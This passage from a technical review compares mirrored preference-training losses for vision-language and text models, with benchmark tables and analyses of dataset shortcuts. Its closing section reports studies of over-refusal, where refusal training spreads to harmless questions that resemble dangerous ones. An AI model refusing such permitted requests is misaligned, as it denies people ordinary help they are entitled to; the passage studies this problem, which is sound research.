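Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 image-prompt pairs, for two epochs each with the same settings. They paired each image with its nearest neighbour in the dataset by CLIP similarity. To make the responses, one model captioned the image and another compared LLaVA's answers with the caption. The second model then wrote a chosen response from the claims that agreed with the caption and a rejected response from those that didn't.

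| Model and training | HallusionBench question accuracy | HallusionBench figure accuracy | Object HalBench hallucination rate | MMHalBench hallucination rate | AMBER accuracy | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 3.95% | 11.56% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 71.8% | 33.3 |
| 7B, DPO | 7.25% | 7.80% | 12.9% | 49.0% | 71.3% | 33.4 |
| 7B, mDPO | 6.81% | 9.53% | 19.9% | 50.0% | 80.6% | 34.2 |
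| 7B, SymMPO | 7.25% | 13.58% | 19.5% | 42.7% | 82.6% | 34.8 |
| 13B, before training | 6.59% | 9.53% | 51.2% | 59.4% | 71.3% | 33.1 |
| 13B, DPO | 10.32% | 10.69% | 15.4% | 45.8% | 69.2% | 33.0 |
| 13B, mDPO | 9.23% | 10.69% | 20.9% | 43.8% | 83.8% | 35.0 |
| 13B, SymMPO | 10.54% | 10.98% | 20.4% | 39.6% | 84.9% | 35.2 |

SymMPO beat mDPO on every measure for both models, usually by a small amount. Some of the largest gaps were on MMHalBench, at seven of 96 answers for the smaller model and four for the larger one. The comparison doesn't show that the partition function caused the difference, because SymMPO also learns from a second correct response, cancels a response-only bias and adds the margin penalty, any of which could have helped.

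HallusionBench's question accuracy is the most direct check for image neglect. On this measure, SymMPO tied with plain DPO on the 7B model and led by 0.22 points on the 13B model. The reported scores rise in steps of that size, so SymMPO answered one more question correctly on the 13B model.

DPO had a much lower hallucination rate on Object HalBench, which tests detailed descriptions. Liu and colleagues suggest that their captions cover objects and the overall scene better than fine details, which adds noise to the training responses. But DPO was trained on the same kind of responses, so this noise could explain the difference only if it harmed mDPO and SymMPO more. DPO may also have hallucinated less because its descriptions were shorter. Feng and colleagues point out that the benchmark's measure doesn't penalise a model for saying less. The SymMPO results don't include the length or coverage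 of the descriptions.

Removing one part of SymMPO at a time from the 7B model gave these results:

| Version | MMHalBench hallucination rate | MMHalBench score | Object HalBench, responses | Object HalBench, object mentions | HallusionBench figure accuracy | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SymMPO | 42.7% | 2.89 | 19.5% | 9.7% | 13.58% | 34.8 |
| Without pair loss | 50.0% | 2.53 | 18.1% | 10.6% | 11.84% | 33.8 |
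| Without margin penalty | 54.2% | 2.40 | 21.1% | 11.0% | 10.98% | 34.5 |
| Without anchor | 59.4% | 2.39 | 21.6% | 11.6% | 11.84% | 36.2 |

Without the pair loss, the MMHalBench hallucination rate rose by 7.3 points. On Object HalBench, fewer responses contained a hallucination, but a larger share of the objects mentioned were hallucinated, so the evidence on detailed descriptions is mixed.

Removing the margin penalty hurt MMHalBench results more than removing the pair loss. This fits the idea that response-only bias matters, since that bias is all the penalty acts on in the two-by-two table. But each version had only one reported run, and the gap between 50.0% and 54.2% is four answers. Removing the anchor, which doesn't follow from DPO either, hurt results the most.

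### Putting both images in one prompt

Deng and colleagues keep the contrast between images but move it into the input. Their method, in-context visual contrastive optimization (IC-VCO), shows the model both images at once and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". Let M stand for the two images together, p for the prompt that points to m, and p′ for the prompt that points to m′. The core comparisons are

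L_multi = −log σ( r(M, p, y) − r(M, p, y′) ) − log σ( r(M, p′, y′) − r(M, p′, y) )

Both responses in each comparison share the same images and prompt, so the partition function cancels. In the flower example, the model always sees both photographs. "Two flowers" wins when the prompt points to the photograph with two flowers, and "one flower" wins when it points to the other.

This is still a mirrored response-side comparison, like SymMPO's, and it penalises a response-only bias in the same way. But here the model can compare the two images while it scores the answers. On edited images, the model ranked the answers correctly more often during training with two-image comparisons than with single-image ones.

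Users normally supply one image, so IC-VCO also trains on ordinary single-image comparisons. An extra term uses the two-image result as a target for the single-image one, but only when the two-image comparison favours the right answer and does so more confidently than the single-image comparison. For example, if the two-image probability is 0.9 and the single-image probability is 0.6, training pulls the single-image probability towards 0.9. Anchors apply to both kinds of input.

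Putting both images in one prompt could introduce a new bias towards one position. Late in training, the two-image comparisons were 8.4 points more accurate when the target image came second. Deng and colleagues randomise the order. Accuracy with single images differed by only 0.6 points between the target-first and target-second examples.

IC-VCO had the highest average in all four settings of the comparison described in the previous section. Its lead over the other symmetric methods was larger on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave than on LLaVA-OneVision. The table also shows how much of each lead comes from BLINK, one of the five benchmarks in the average, which tests visual perception.

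| | Interleave, generated images | Interleave, edited images | OneVision, generated images | OneVision, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC-VCO average | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |
| Lead over S-VCO | 2.02 | 1.94 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Part from BLINK | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Lead over SymMPO | 1.33 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Part from BLINK | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

BLINK accounts for more than half of IC-VCO's lead over SymMPO in three of the four settings. Many BLINK questions involve several images, and IC-VCO is the only method in the comparison that trains on two images at once. That training may explain part of its lead.

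Other scores fell, including Interleave's score on AMBER's questions about relations between objects, which dropped from 74.51 before training to 70.47 after IC-VCO with edited images. S-VCO instead raised it to 79.15. Deng and colleagues note that only 828 of their 19,453 edited samples change a relation.

The full method also has parts that aren't needed to handle the partition function. Without the single-image branch, IC-VCO averaged 62.69 on Interleave with edited images, compared with 62.11 for SymMPO. With BLINK excluded, this version averaged 66.2 and SymMPO averaged 66.3. The shared prompt alone therefore shows no clear advantage over comparing responses under each image separately.

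### Does the offset matter in practice?

Deng and colleagues ran the only experiment that directly addresses this question. With single images, a loss that compared images scored 1.97 points lower than DPO on the generated-image data and 0.56 points lower on the edited-image data. They then created a similar mismatch within IC-VCO by comparing the same response under the two pointing prompts, which also lowered the score, but by less.

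We would expect this pattern if the objection is correct. Edited images resemble the originals more closely than generated images do, so their partition functions should differ less from the originals' and the offset should do less harm. The partition functions of two prompts that differ in one word should differ even less.

But each of these changes also replaced rows with columns, which could lower the scores even if every offset were zero. Generated images may also contain more clues for an image-only shortcut, which would explain the larger drop just as well. The result doesn't hold everywhere, since mirrored columns did slightly better than mirrored rows in most of the NaturalBench tests described earlier.

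Losses with the supposed flaw have also improved many models, as mDPO and S-VCO did in the experiments described earlier. These results show that a loss can work despite the offset, but not how much better it would have worked without it.

The tests of PEA-DPO are useful here because its final loss does not follow from DPO's derivation. Feng and colleagues write the reward with a partition function that depends on the image, but still compare an original image with a masked copy. For their experiments, they drop the reference model, compare average log-probabilities per token, and replace the logistic curve with one that is flat once the margin reaches a set target. The resulting loss still compares images under one response, but it has no implicit reward and so no partition function to omit.

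Training LLaVA-1.5-7B with both the image comparison and the response comparison lowered its MMHalBench hallucination rate from 54% to 36%. Training with only one of them gave rates of 45% and 38%. The paper's labels are ambiguous about which rate belongs to the image comparison, but either way it helped, alone and when added to the response comparison. Some of the improvement may come from more cautious descriptions, since the model's coverage of the objects in AMBER's images fell from 51.0% to 46.7%.

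A cleaner test would keep the image comparison and change only the offset. Researchers could assign each image pair a fixed random value c, say between −2 and 2, and add it to the margin throughout training. In a mirrored loss, they would add c to one half and subtract it from the other. If scores barely changed, omitting a partition function of that size would probably be harmless. If scores fell steadily as the range of c widened, the objection would matter in practice, and researchers would next need to estimate how large the offsets are in real image pairs.

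## What must the second pair be like?

Ordinary preference data lacks the second image and matching response that a mirrored comparison needs, so each research group that used mirrored comparisons had to build its own pairs. A poorly built pair can let a model lower even a symmetric loss without understanding the images.

### Three sources of second images

Wu and colleagues trained S-VCO on MVC, a set of 11,149 image pairs that they drew from CounterCurate and a similar collection, FineCops-Ref. Most pairs contain an original image and an edited copy. The two images differ in an object or one of its attributes in 7,189 pairs, in the number of objects in 919, and in the objects' positions in 3,041.

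Editing software doesn't always make the requested change, so the researchers filtered the pairs with two encoders. DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, is sensitive to visual detail. They discarded pairs with a DINOv2 similarity above 0.5, since a nearly identical copy may not contain the intended change. SigLIP, an encoder of the same type as CLIP, compares the overall meaning of two images. They kept only pairs with a SigLIP similarity above 0.7 to remove pairs with unrelated content. The remaining pairs are also difficult for vision-language models, many of which receive their images through an encoder like SigLIP. The researchers did not apply the filter to pairs that swap left and right.

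The source collections had only short captions, so GPT-4o wrote a question that both captions in a pair could answer, then rephrased the captions as replies.

For their VTC dataset, Kim and Yoon searched about 17 million images from five public collections for pairs that CLIP encodes as nearly alike but DINOv2 encodes as different. None of the pairs contains an edited copy. GPT-4o sorted the 5,025 pairs they kept into nine kinds of difference, with light human checking, and wrote a prompt and two responses for each pair. The two responses use the same wording except where the images differ.

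Natural pairs limit researchers to the differences they find. In VTC, 1,745 pairs differ in colour or appearance, but only 91 differ in an object's state, such as whether the ground is wet. A larger search might help, because Kim and Yoon compared images only within batches of 2,048, which covers about one in 8,300 possible pairs.

SymMPO uses the simplest method. Liu and colleagues paired each image with its nearest neighbour by CLIP similarity. They then generated a response to the same prompt for the second image, using the same process as for the first.

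| | MVC | VTC | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second image | Mostly an edited copy | A different, similar image | Nearest neighbour in the dataset |
| Similarity in overall meaning | SigLIP above 0.7 | CLIP above 0.95 | Highest CLIP similarity available |
| Similarity in visual detail | DINOv2 below 0.5 | DINOv2 below 0.6 | No limit reported |
| Source of second response | Caption rephrased by GPT-4o | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3, from claims in LLaVA's answers |

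Pairing an image with its nearest neighbour can produce a weak contrast. One of SymMPO's training prompts is a question about how the people in a picture know each other. The first image shows two men and a woman at a dining table, and the second shows two men, a woman and a child. Both responses describe people sharing a meal, so much of each response is true of both images. The prompt may also fit the second image badly, because its author wrote it for the first. For example, a question about the colour of an umbrella has no ordinary answer if the second image has no umbrella.

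Deng and colleagues can work in the opposite direction. If a rejected response contains a hallucinated detail, their method edits the image to make that detail true.

### How much does the choice of images matter?

To test their filtering and rewriting, Wu and colleagues trained S-VCO on 11,149 random pairs from the same sources without either step. Training on these raw pairs improved on the untrained model by an average of 6.83%, compared with 8.59% for MVC. The results were worse than with MVC on four of the nine scores, better on three and equal on two. More than half of the gap came from MMVet, a test of general abilities.

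The comparison doesn't show which step helped. The mix of difference types probably changed too, since position changes make up about 45% of the source collections but only 27% of MVC.

Liu and colleagues tested their method, SymMPO, with several kinds of second image: neighbours, noisy copies, crops with half the original width and height, completely black images, and synthetic images generated from LLaVA's captions. SymMPO beat mDPO with every type except black images. We would expect this, because a question like "How many flowers are there?" has no meaningful answer for a black image, and SymMPO needs an answer for the second image. mDPO avoids this problem because it uses only the first image's response. Crops also worked less well than neighbours, noisy copies or synthetic images, perhaps because cropping can remove the object the prompt asks about.

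Kim and Yoon compared five kinds of losing image with a one-sided loss. The table shows MMHalBench scores and accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions.

| Losing image | MMHalBench score | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Similar image from VTC | 2.44 | 81.7% |
| Crop | 2.42 | 81.4% |
| Image with diffusion noise | 2.39 | 80.8% |
| Black image | 2.39 | 81.2% |
| Random training image | 2.35 | 80.9% |

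These differences are small. The gap between VTC images and crops totals about two grade points across the 96 MMHalBench questions. The experiment also can't show how well each kind of image would work in a mirrored comparison, because the loss never used a second correct response.

In Deng and colleagues' comparison of losses, described earlier, every method had a higher average score with edited images than with generated ones, on both models. The edited images were much closer to the originals, with a mean CLIP similarity of 94.72, compared with 72.88 for the generated images. The runs with edited images also used an extra loss for edited words, which may account for part of the improvement.

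### Charts drawn from code

Charts allow much more control than photographs. For the ChartCF pairs, Bao and colleagues had GPT-5 edit the plotting code, changing only the elements that determine the answer, such as the height of one bar. The instructions asked for changes that people could easily see, such as a change of at least 15–25% in a numerical value.

The pairs also work with a symmetric loss. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 4,000 pairs with several losses. ChartQA, like CharXiv, tests models on real charts.

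| Loss | CharXiv | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 61.36 | 83.04 |
| ChartCF: DPO and one-sided image comparison | 68.94 | 87.00 |
| mDPO: ChartCF's loss with an anchor | 68.10 | 87.28 |
| One-sided S-VCO | 68.42 | 86.04 |
| S-VCO | 69.34 | 86.44 |
| ChartCF and S-VCO combined | 68.44 | 87.08 |

A separate group tested S-VCO with and without its mirrored half. The mirrored half added 0.92 points on CharXiv, or 46 of its 5,000 questions, and 0.40 points on ChartQA, so it helped here as it did in the original experiment by Wu and colleagues. But it accounted for only about 12% of S-VCO's gain on CharXiv, compared with 30% of the average gain in the original experiment. That fits the idea that mirroring helps less when the second image has no editing marks, though the two experiments used different models and benchmarks.

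The choice of pairs had a much larger effect than the choice of loss. Bao and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to rate how similar the charts in each pair looked, and trained with ChartCF's loss on different halves of the data. They made a second dataset in which GPT-5 changed both the answer and irrelevant features, such as colours and unrelated data points. The table gives CharXiv scores.

| Training pairs | Only the answer changes | Irrelevant features also change |
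|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 67.10 | 64.56 |
| 5,000 least similar | 69.26 | 59.46 |
| 5,000 most similar | 61.80 | 61.44 |

The paper gives an average of 56.26 for the least similar pairs with irrelevant changes, but its separate scores for descriptive and reasoning questions imply an average of 59.46, which this report uses. Both figures are lower than the model's score before training.

Irrelevant changes give the model other ways to tell the charts apart. If the second chart has a new colour scheme as well as a shorter bar, the model can learn to recognise the colours and ignore the bar.

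The most similar pairs barely improved the model, even when only the answer changed. The reward split suggests why. If the visual encoder produces the same features for both flower images, A equals C and B equals D. The match gap d and the image preference v are therefore both zero, and only the answer preference u can change. As shown earlier, ordinary DPO rewards a larger u, whereas mirrored rows keep u at zero.

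By this reasoning, a model trained with ChartCF's loss learns a bias from a pair it can't tell apart, but with mirrored rows it learns nothing from that pair. Bao and colleagues didn't repeat the similarity test with a symmetric loss, so this prediction is untested. MVC and VTC avoid many such pairs by limiting DINOv2 similarity.

### Shortcuts that mirroring cannot cancel

Mirroring doesn't penalise a shortcut that depends on a combination of clues, such as the rule "edited images go with answers in GPT-4o's style". The following argument is based on the reward split, and none of the experiments above tested it directly.

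Suppose the image with one flower is an edited copy of the image with two. People wrote the answers for all the original images in the dataset, and GPT-4o wrote the answers for all the edited ones. The model can learn two things about a pair: whether the number of flowers is right, which contributes c to the match gap, and whether the style of the answer fits the type of image, which contributes s. The rewards, measured from their average, are

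A = D = (c + s)/2

B = C = −(c + s)/2

All four margins are c + s, so d = c + s and both biases are zero. A model that has learned only to count (c = 4, s = 0) has the same symmetric loss, 0.04, as one that has learned only the style rule (c = 0, s = 4).

The difference appears when the model sees an unedited photograph of one flower. Suppose that c is 1 and s is 3. The rewards for four possible answers are then:

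| Answer | In the human style | In GPT-4o's style |
|---|---|---|
| "One flower" (right) | 2 | −1 |
| "Two flowers" (wrong) | 1 | −2 |

The wrong answer in the human style now has a higher reward than the right answer in GPT-4o's style. If both answers have the same style, the right one leads by only 1, although every margin in training was 4.

To use this shortcut, a model has to recognise both the edited image and its answer. Let a be the probability of picking out the edited image in a pair, and b the probability of picking out the answer written for it. If mistakes about images and answers are independent, the shortcut joins the images to the right answers with probability

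½ + 2(a − ½)(b − ½)

If a is 95% and b is 90%, the shortcut is right 86% of the time. If b falls to 50%, the shortcut is no better than guessing, even if every edited image is easy to spot. Developers therefore only need to remove the clue from one side, either the answers or the images.

**Uniform wording.** The two responses in a VTC pair share their wording, and SymMPO uses the same process to write both of its mirrored responses. MVC allows more variation. GPT-4o rewrote both responses, but its instructions labelled one "chosen" and the other "rejected" and called for varied language. One example in the instructions has an air stunt "positioned above" a snowy mound in one response and "located below" it in the other. Such variation is harmless unless certain phrases regularly appear with edited images. Researchers could check this by training a text classifier to predict which response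 belongs to the edited image.

**Editing both images.** A developer could also pass the original through the editing software without asking for a change. Two 2026 papers have used this idea for other purposes. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* regenerated existing images, without changing their labels, using the image model that made its altered ones. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* ran images through an editor with no requested change, to check for differences that the editor itself introduces. But an edit with no requested change may leave fainter marks than a real one. A stricter version would make a real edit to both images, for example by editing a picture of three flowers once to show two and once to show one.

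**Natural pairs or shared rendering.** Unedited images have no editing marks to recognise, and charts drawn by the same code have a similar advantage. This advantage may matter for ChartCF, because GPT-5 wrote only the second chart's answers and the original answers came from an existing dataset. Bao and colleagues told GPT-5 not to use words such as "modified" or "updated" in its answers, which removes the most obvious clue from the text as well.

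Even with uniform wording, the facts themselves can reveal which image was edited. For example, editing software may be better at removing objects than adding them, so the answers for edited images would tend to be smaller numbers and "no". The developer could break this link by making equal numbers of edits that add and remove objects.

A direct experiment would train two models on the same edited pairs with the same symmetric loss. In the first model's training data, the answers for edited images would always have a distinctive style, while in the second's, the two styles would be assigned at random within each pair. If the first model did worse than the second on unedited photographs, it would probably have learned the shortcut.

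### When the second answer is wrong

Under a mirrored loss, a failed image edit teaches the model something false. If the software is supposed to remove one of two flowers but leaves both, the loss rewards "one flower" for a picture that still shows two.

*SafetyPairs* (2025), which used edited pairs to test whether models recognise unsafe images, found that text-based editing was prone to errors. It therefore had to check each edited image with a set of questions and regenerate the failures. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* also had to reject many generated images. The rejections were consistent with a bias in image models towards familiar attributes and arrangements, though some were due to ambiguity or poor image quality.

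Failures of this kind can create a bias because they affect only one side of the pair. Suppose a share ε of the edits leaves two flowers in the picture, and the model can't see any editing marks. Let p be the margin by which it prefers "two flowers" when it sees two flowers. The part of the mirrored response-side loss that depends on p is

L = −log σ(p) − ε log σ(−p)

which is lowest at p = log(1/ε). The best margin is 3.9 if 2% of edits fail and 2.3 if 10% fail. Nothing limits the opposite margin for pictures that really show one flower, so the errors favour "one flower" overall.

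If the model can see editing marks, failed edits further favour the shortcut of matching those marks to a distinctive answer style. When 10% of edits fail, counting the flowers gives the labelled answer for only 90% of the second images, while the shortcut gives it every time.

Ambiguous edits are also a problem. To avoid them, *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) instructed its planning model to change one object or attribute per edit. Each edit had to make the new answer clearly true and the old one clearly false, and the planner had to reject any option that would leave two plausible answers.

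Plotting code makes these conditions easier to meet for charts. Bao and colleagues obtained a valid second chart for 10,428 of 10,512 original charts, retrying failures up to twice. When people inspected 100 pairs, 98 passed every check, including a check that the new answer was correct. The method works only for charts whose plotting code is available.

### What the second response costs

Liu and colleagues list the extra response as a limitation of SymMPO because it adds computation. They saved money by captioning images with an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, instead of a commercial vision-language model. Each neighbour comes from the same dataset, so its caption can probably be reused, but the neighbour still needs a new answer to the first image's prompt.

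Training also takes more compute. For each example, mDPO scores three combinations of image and response, while SymMPO scores five because it also scores the second image's response with each image.

The published prices for making pairs are low. The 10,000 chart pairs cost about $427, nearly all of it for GPT-5. Bao and colleagues kept 4,000 of them, so each kept pair cost about 11 cents. For photographs, *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* reports 4,396 successful edits from 5,079 attempts, which took about 17 hours of processing and cost about 643 yuan, not including the cost of planning the edits.

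A cheaper model than GPT-5 can also write the chart edits. Qwen2.5-VL scored 66.24 on CharXiv when trained on 2,000 pairs made by Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model that developers can run themselves, and 67.58 when trained on the same number made by GPT-5.

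## Does mirroring work for text-only models?

A text-only model can train on mirrored pairs if two instructions take the place of the two images. Suppose one instruction asks for a description of Paris in fewer than 100 words, and another asks for at least 100 words. The same four combinations arise:

| | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| **"Fewer than 100 words"** | A (match) | B (mismatch) |
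| **"At least 100 words"** | C (mismatch) | D (match) |

The reward split from the flower example applies unchanged. Here u is a general preference for short descriptions, v is a preference for the first instruction regardless of the response, and d is the match gap. Text also has a practical advantage because a developer can change an instruction without leaving editing marks.

Mirrored text pairs have helped models follow detailed instructions, but most of the gain remained in the one experiment that removed the mirrored half. Paired data more clearly reduces needless refusals, although that evidence comes from supervised training rather than preference losses.

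### Two instructions inside one sigmoid

*IOPO* (Input-Output Preference Optimization) trains models on instructions with several constraints, such as a word limit, a tone and an output format. Zhang and colleagues started from their own dataset, TRACE, which has 119,345 training instructions with an average of 4.36 constraints each. A larger model, Qwen2-72B, wrote and graded the responses, and the researchers kept only those with full marks.

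To make a pair, Qwen2-72B added, deleted or revised some constraints in an instruction x₁, aiming for a new instruction x₂ that the old response y₁ would fail. It then wrote a response y₂ for x₂, which also had to earn full marks. The loss ranks the two matches, as a group, above the two mismatches. Each group's score is the sum of its rewards, so the Bradley-Terry model gives

L = −log σ( (A + D) − (B + C) )

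IOPO puts all four log-ratios inside one sigmoid. Each instruction appears once in each group, so the partition functions cancel. The expression in the brackets equals 2d, so IOPO neither rewards nor corrects a fixed preference for a response or an instruction.

The paper describes the loss as a mixture of "output" comparisons, between cells in a row, and "input" comparisons, between cells in a column. The two output margins add up to 2d, and so do the two input margins, so removing the input comparisons and doubling the weight of the output ones would not change the loss. IOPO therefore makes the same comparisons as two mirrored DPO losses, and the only difference is that IOPO adds the margins before applying the sigmoid.

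Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on 1,042 TRACE instructions and three other benchmarks. The table gives the average of the eight reported scores. The two rows with separate losses come from the paper's ablation, which removes the "input" or "output" comparisons but keeps the mirrored pair as a second training example.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
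| Before this training | 58.5 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| Mirrored columns, separate losses | 64.6 | 70.7 |
| Mirrored rows, separate losses | 65.2 | 70.6 |
| IOPO | 66.7 | 72.0 |

IOPO beat DPO by an average of 2.8 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama. The largest gains were on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that simple rules can check. Under strict scoring, Qwen's responses met every constraint on 52.7% of IFEval prompts after DPO and 59.9% after IOPO. For Llama, the shares were 71.5% after DPO and 78.2% after IOPO. On the six scores from the other benchmarks, the average gain was about 1.6 points on Qwen and 1.5 on Llama.

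The DPO runs also used different data. Qwen2-72B wrote deliberately worse answers as the losers, so the losers may have shared a recognisable style. In the IOPO pairs, both responses had earned full marks and each wins once. IOPO's gain over DPO could come from the better losers, the mirroring or the single sigmoid.

More surprisingly, separate losses scored 1.3 to 2.1 points lower than a single sigmoid, even though they penalise a bias that it ignores. Zhang and colleagues also compared IOPO with DPO trained on both mirrored pairs, to equalise the number of tokens. IOPO still scored higher, which they attribute to its better modelling of constraints. The algebra suggests that the placement of the sigmoid made the difference, but they report no repeated runs to rule out chance.

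One possible reason is that some mismatched responses still satisfy the prompt they're paired with. Suppose x₁ asks for a description of Paris in fewer than 100 words, and x₂ adds that it must be a numbered list. A short numbered list satisfies both prompts, so cell B contains a valid response. If x₂ instead deletes a constraint from x₁, y₁ still meets all the remaining constraints, so cell C contains a valid response. Both mismatched responses can be invalid only if x₂ revises a constraint.

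If the three kinds of change were equally common in the final data, the constraints would give no reason to prefer the winner in about a third of the separate comparisons. IOPO's single sigmoid handles these cases better than separate losses do. In the numbered-list example, y₂ is acceptable under both instructions, so a general preference for y₂ is partly justified. Separate losses discourage that preference, while IOPO allows it. Qwen2-72B checked the finished groups and may have removed some of these cases, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

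An appendix to the paper comes close to isolating the mirror. To save memory, Zhang and colleagues dropped the half of the loss that treats cell D as the winner:

L = −log σ( 2A − B − C )

The margin is now 2d + u + v, so both biases can lower the loss. This one-sided version still beat DPO by an average of 2.03 points and was 0.48 points behind full IOPO, so it kept about four-fifths of IOPO's gain over DPO without the mirrored half. It also did better on average than either version with separate mirrored losses.

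This result is weak evidence about how harmful u and v would be in other data. The same model wrote both responses to the same standard, so the winners may have had no common style for a model to learn. Compared with DPO, the simplified loss needed about 1.5 times as much memory and the full loss needed twice as much.

### Rewriting the instruction to fit the response

A developer can change an instruction to suit an existing response instead of writing a new response for a changed instruction. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this to remove contradictory training signals from preference data.

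Developers often choose the winner by counting the constraints each response meets. Suppose there are six constraints, and one response meets 1 to 4 while another meets 4 to 6. The first wins four to three, but training on the pair also teaches the model to prefer breaking constraints 5 and 6.

The method, RPO, reverses each constraint that the response failed to meet. If a response ran too long, "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words", and the response now complies. Huang and colleagues then rewrite the original instruction again to fit the other response, which produces a second pair in which that other response is preferred.

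The two rewritten instructions are opposites on exactly those constraints where the responses differed. If there are g such constraints, the loss for the two pairs is

L = −log σ( A − B − γg ) − log σ( D − C − γg )

where γ is 0.05, so pairs that differ more need a larger margin. These are mirrored rows with separate losses. The term γg is the same in both halves, so for a fixed d the loss is still lowest when u is zero. And since each constraint becomes its opposite, both mismatches are real.

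Huang and colleagues tested RPO on multi-turn conversations using SysBench and Multi-IF. SysBench measures how well a model follows a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it before a conversation. Multi-IF extends IFEval to three turns. The table gives the average score on each benchmark.

| Model | SysBench, before | SysBench, DPO | SysBench, RPO | Multi-IF, before | Multi-IF, DPO | Multi-IF, RPO |
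|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 70.6 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.6 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 66.6 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

RPO scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 7.2 points. It also had more training data, because rewriting instructions yields more usable pairs from the same responses, but this does not explain its lead. When both methods used 5,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62.5 on SysBench after DPO and 66.2 after RPO. With 20,000 pairs, the averages were 62.5 and 67.1.

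These experiments don't isolate the effect of mirroring, because RPO also removes contradictory training signals. When Huang and colleagues sampled five ordinary responses per query, only 63% of queries yielded a winner that was at least as good as the loser on every constraint. Reversal raised that share to 100%.

When trained on only 5,000 pairs, the model still kept most of its lead over DPO. If the researchers drew those pairs at random from the full 20,000, about three-quarters of them lost their mirrored partner. The cleaner labels, or the balance of roles across the dataset, may therefore matter more than including each pair's mirrored partner. Researchers could test this directly by rewriting instructions only for the response that originally met more constraints, so that this response always won.

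Larger differences between the responses also helped. A model trained on 5,000 pairs that differed on at least three constraints fully satisfied 69.9% of SysBench instructions, compared with 67.7% when the pairs differed on only one. Huang and colleagues suggest that a single grading error is less likely to reverse the winner when the responses differ more. The method is limited because some constraints have no usable opposite.

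### Comparing answers to different instructions

A preference loss can also compare two instruction-response pairs that have nothing in common. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, asked annotators which of two responses better answered its own instruction. One response might suggest a bath for a scratching dog, and the other might refuse to recommend a chilli recipe. Their loss, joint preference optimization or JPO, uses the probability of the instruction and response together:

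L = −log σ( β log [ π(x₁, y₁) / π_ref(x₁, y₁) ] − β log [ π(x₂, y₂) / π_ref(x₂, y₂) ] )

Since π(x, y) = π(x) · π(y | x), the margin is A − D + t, where t comes from the probabilities of the instructions themselves. In the two-by-two split, this equals

A − D + t = u + v + t

The match gap disappears because both cells are matches. In a larger table, part of the match term can remain, since one response may fit its instruction better than another fits its own. But the loss doesn't reward this more than a general preference for the winning response or the winning instruction. A model could even lower the loss through t alone, by making the winning instruction's text more predictable, without changing any of its answers.

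A mirrored comparison that swaps the responses could not fix this, because it would compare B with C. Both are mismatches, so neither should be preferred.

Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogues, with GPT-3.5 Turbo choosing the winners. JPO used both ordinary comparisons and comparisons across instructions. Its win rate against the datasets' reference responses was 5.2 points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on dialogues.

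JPO had about twice as many comparisons as DPO in that experiment. In a summarization test where both had the same amount of data, and half of JPO's was ordinary comparisons, JPO won 71.9% of the time and still led DPO by 4.2 points. Training only on comparisons across instructions gave a win rate of 71.7%.

We can't tell from these scores whether the model learned u, v or a better match. Clear, well-organised writing improves almost any summary, so a general preference for it is useful and would raise the win rate. ChatGPT also chose the winners for training and judged the test responses, so the scores could favour a model that had learned ChatGPT's preferences.

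Annotators' preferences depended heavily on how responses were paired. When they compared a response that had beaten an alternative for its own instruction with one that had lost, they failed to prefer the earlier winner 48% of the time. They chose the earlier loser in 19% of cases and called most of the rest ties.

Bansal and colleagues also warn against pairing very different instructions. If one asks how to cook fried rice and the other asks for help with a theft, annotators may favour the harmless request or the harmful one, whatever the quality of the responses. This would put an input-only bias into the labels, so the researchers suggest comparing only similar instructions.

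### Refusing harmless look-alikes

Refusal training involves two inputs, a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it, and two responses, a refusal and a helpful answer. If developers train only on harmful requests, the refusal is always the preferred response, so a model can lower the loss by refusing everything.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political requests for manipulation and targeted persuasion. Training on about 40,000 refusals raised its refusal rate on such requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. But its refusal rate on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous, also rose from 2% to 74%.

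Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation for how refusals spread. A training step on one prompt changes the model's output on other prompts, and the size of the change depends on how similarly the prompts affect the model's parameters:

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here x is the harmful prompt used in training, x′ is another prompt, and K measures the similarity of their gradients. A harmless question, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), can have a high K with a harmful prompt. Lu and colleagues compared 25 harmful prompts with 25 harmless look-alikes and found that the similarity stayed high throughout refusal training. Training on refusals alone therefore gave the model little training signal for telling the two groups apart.

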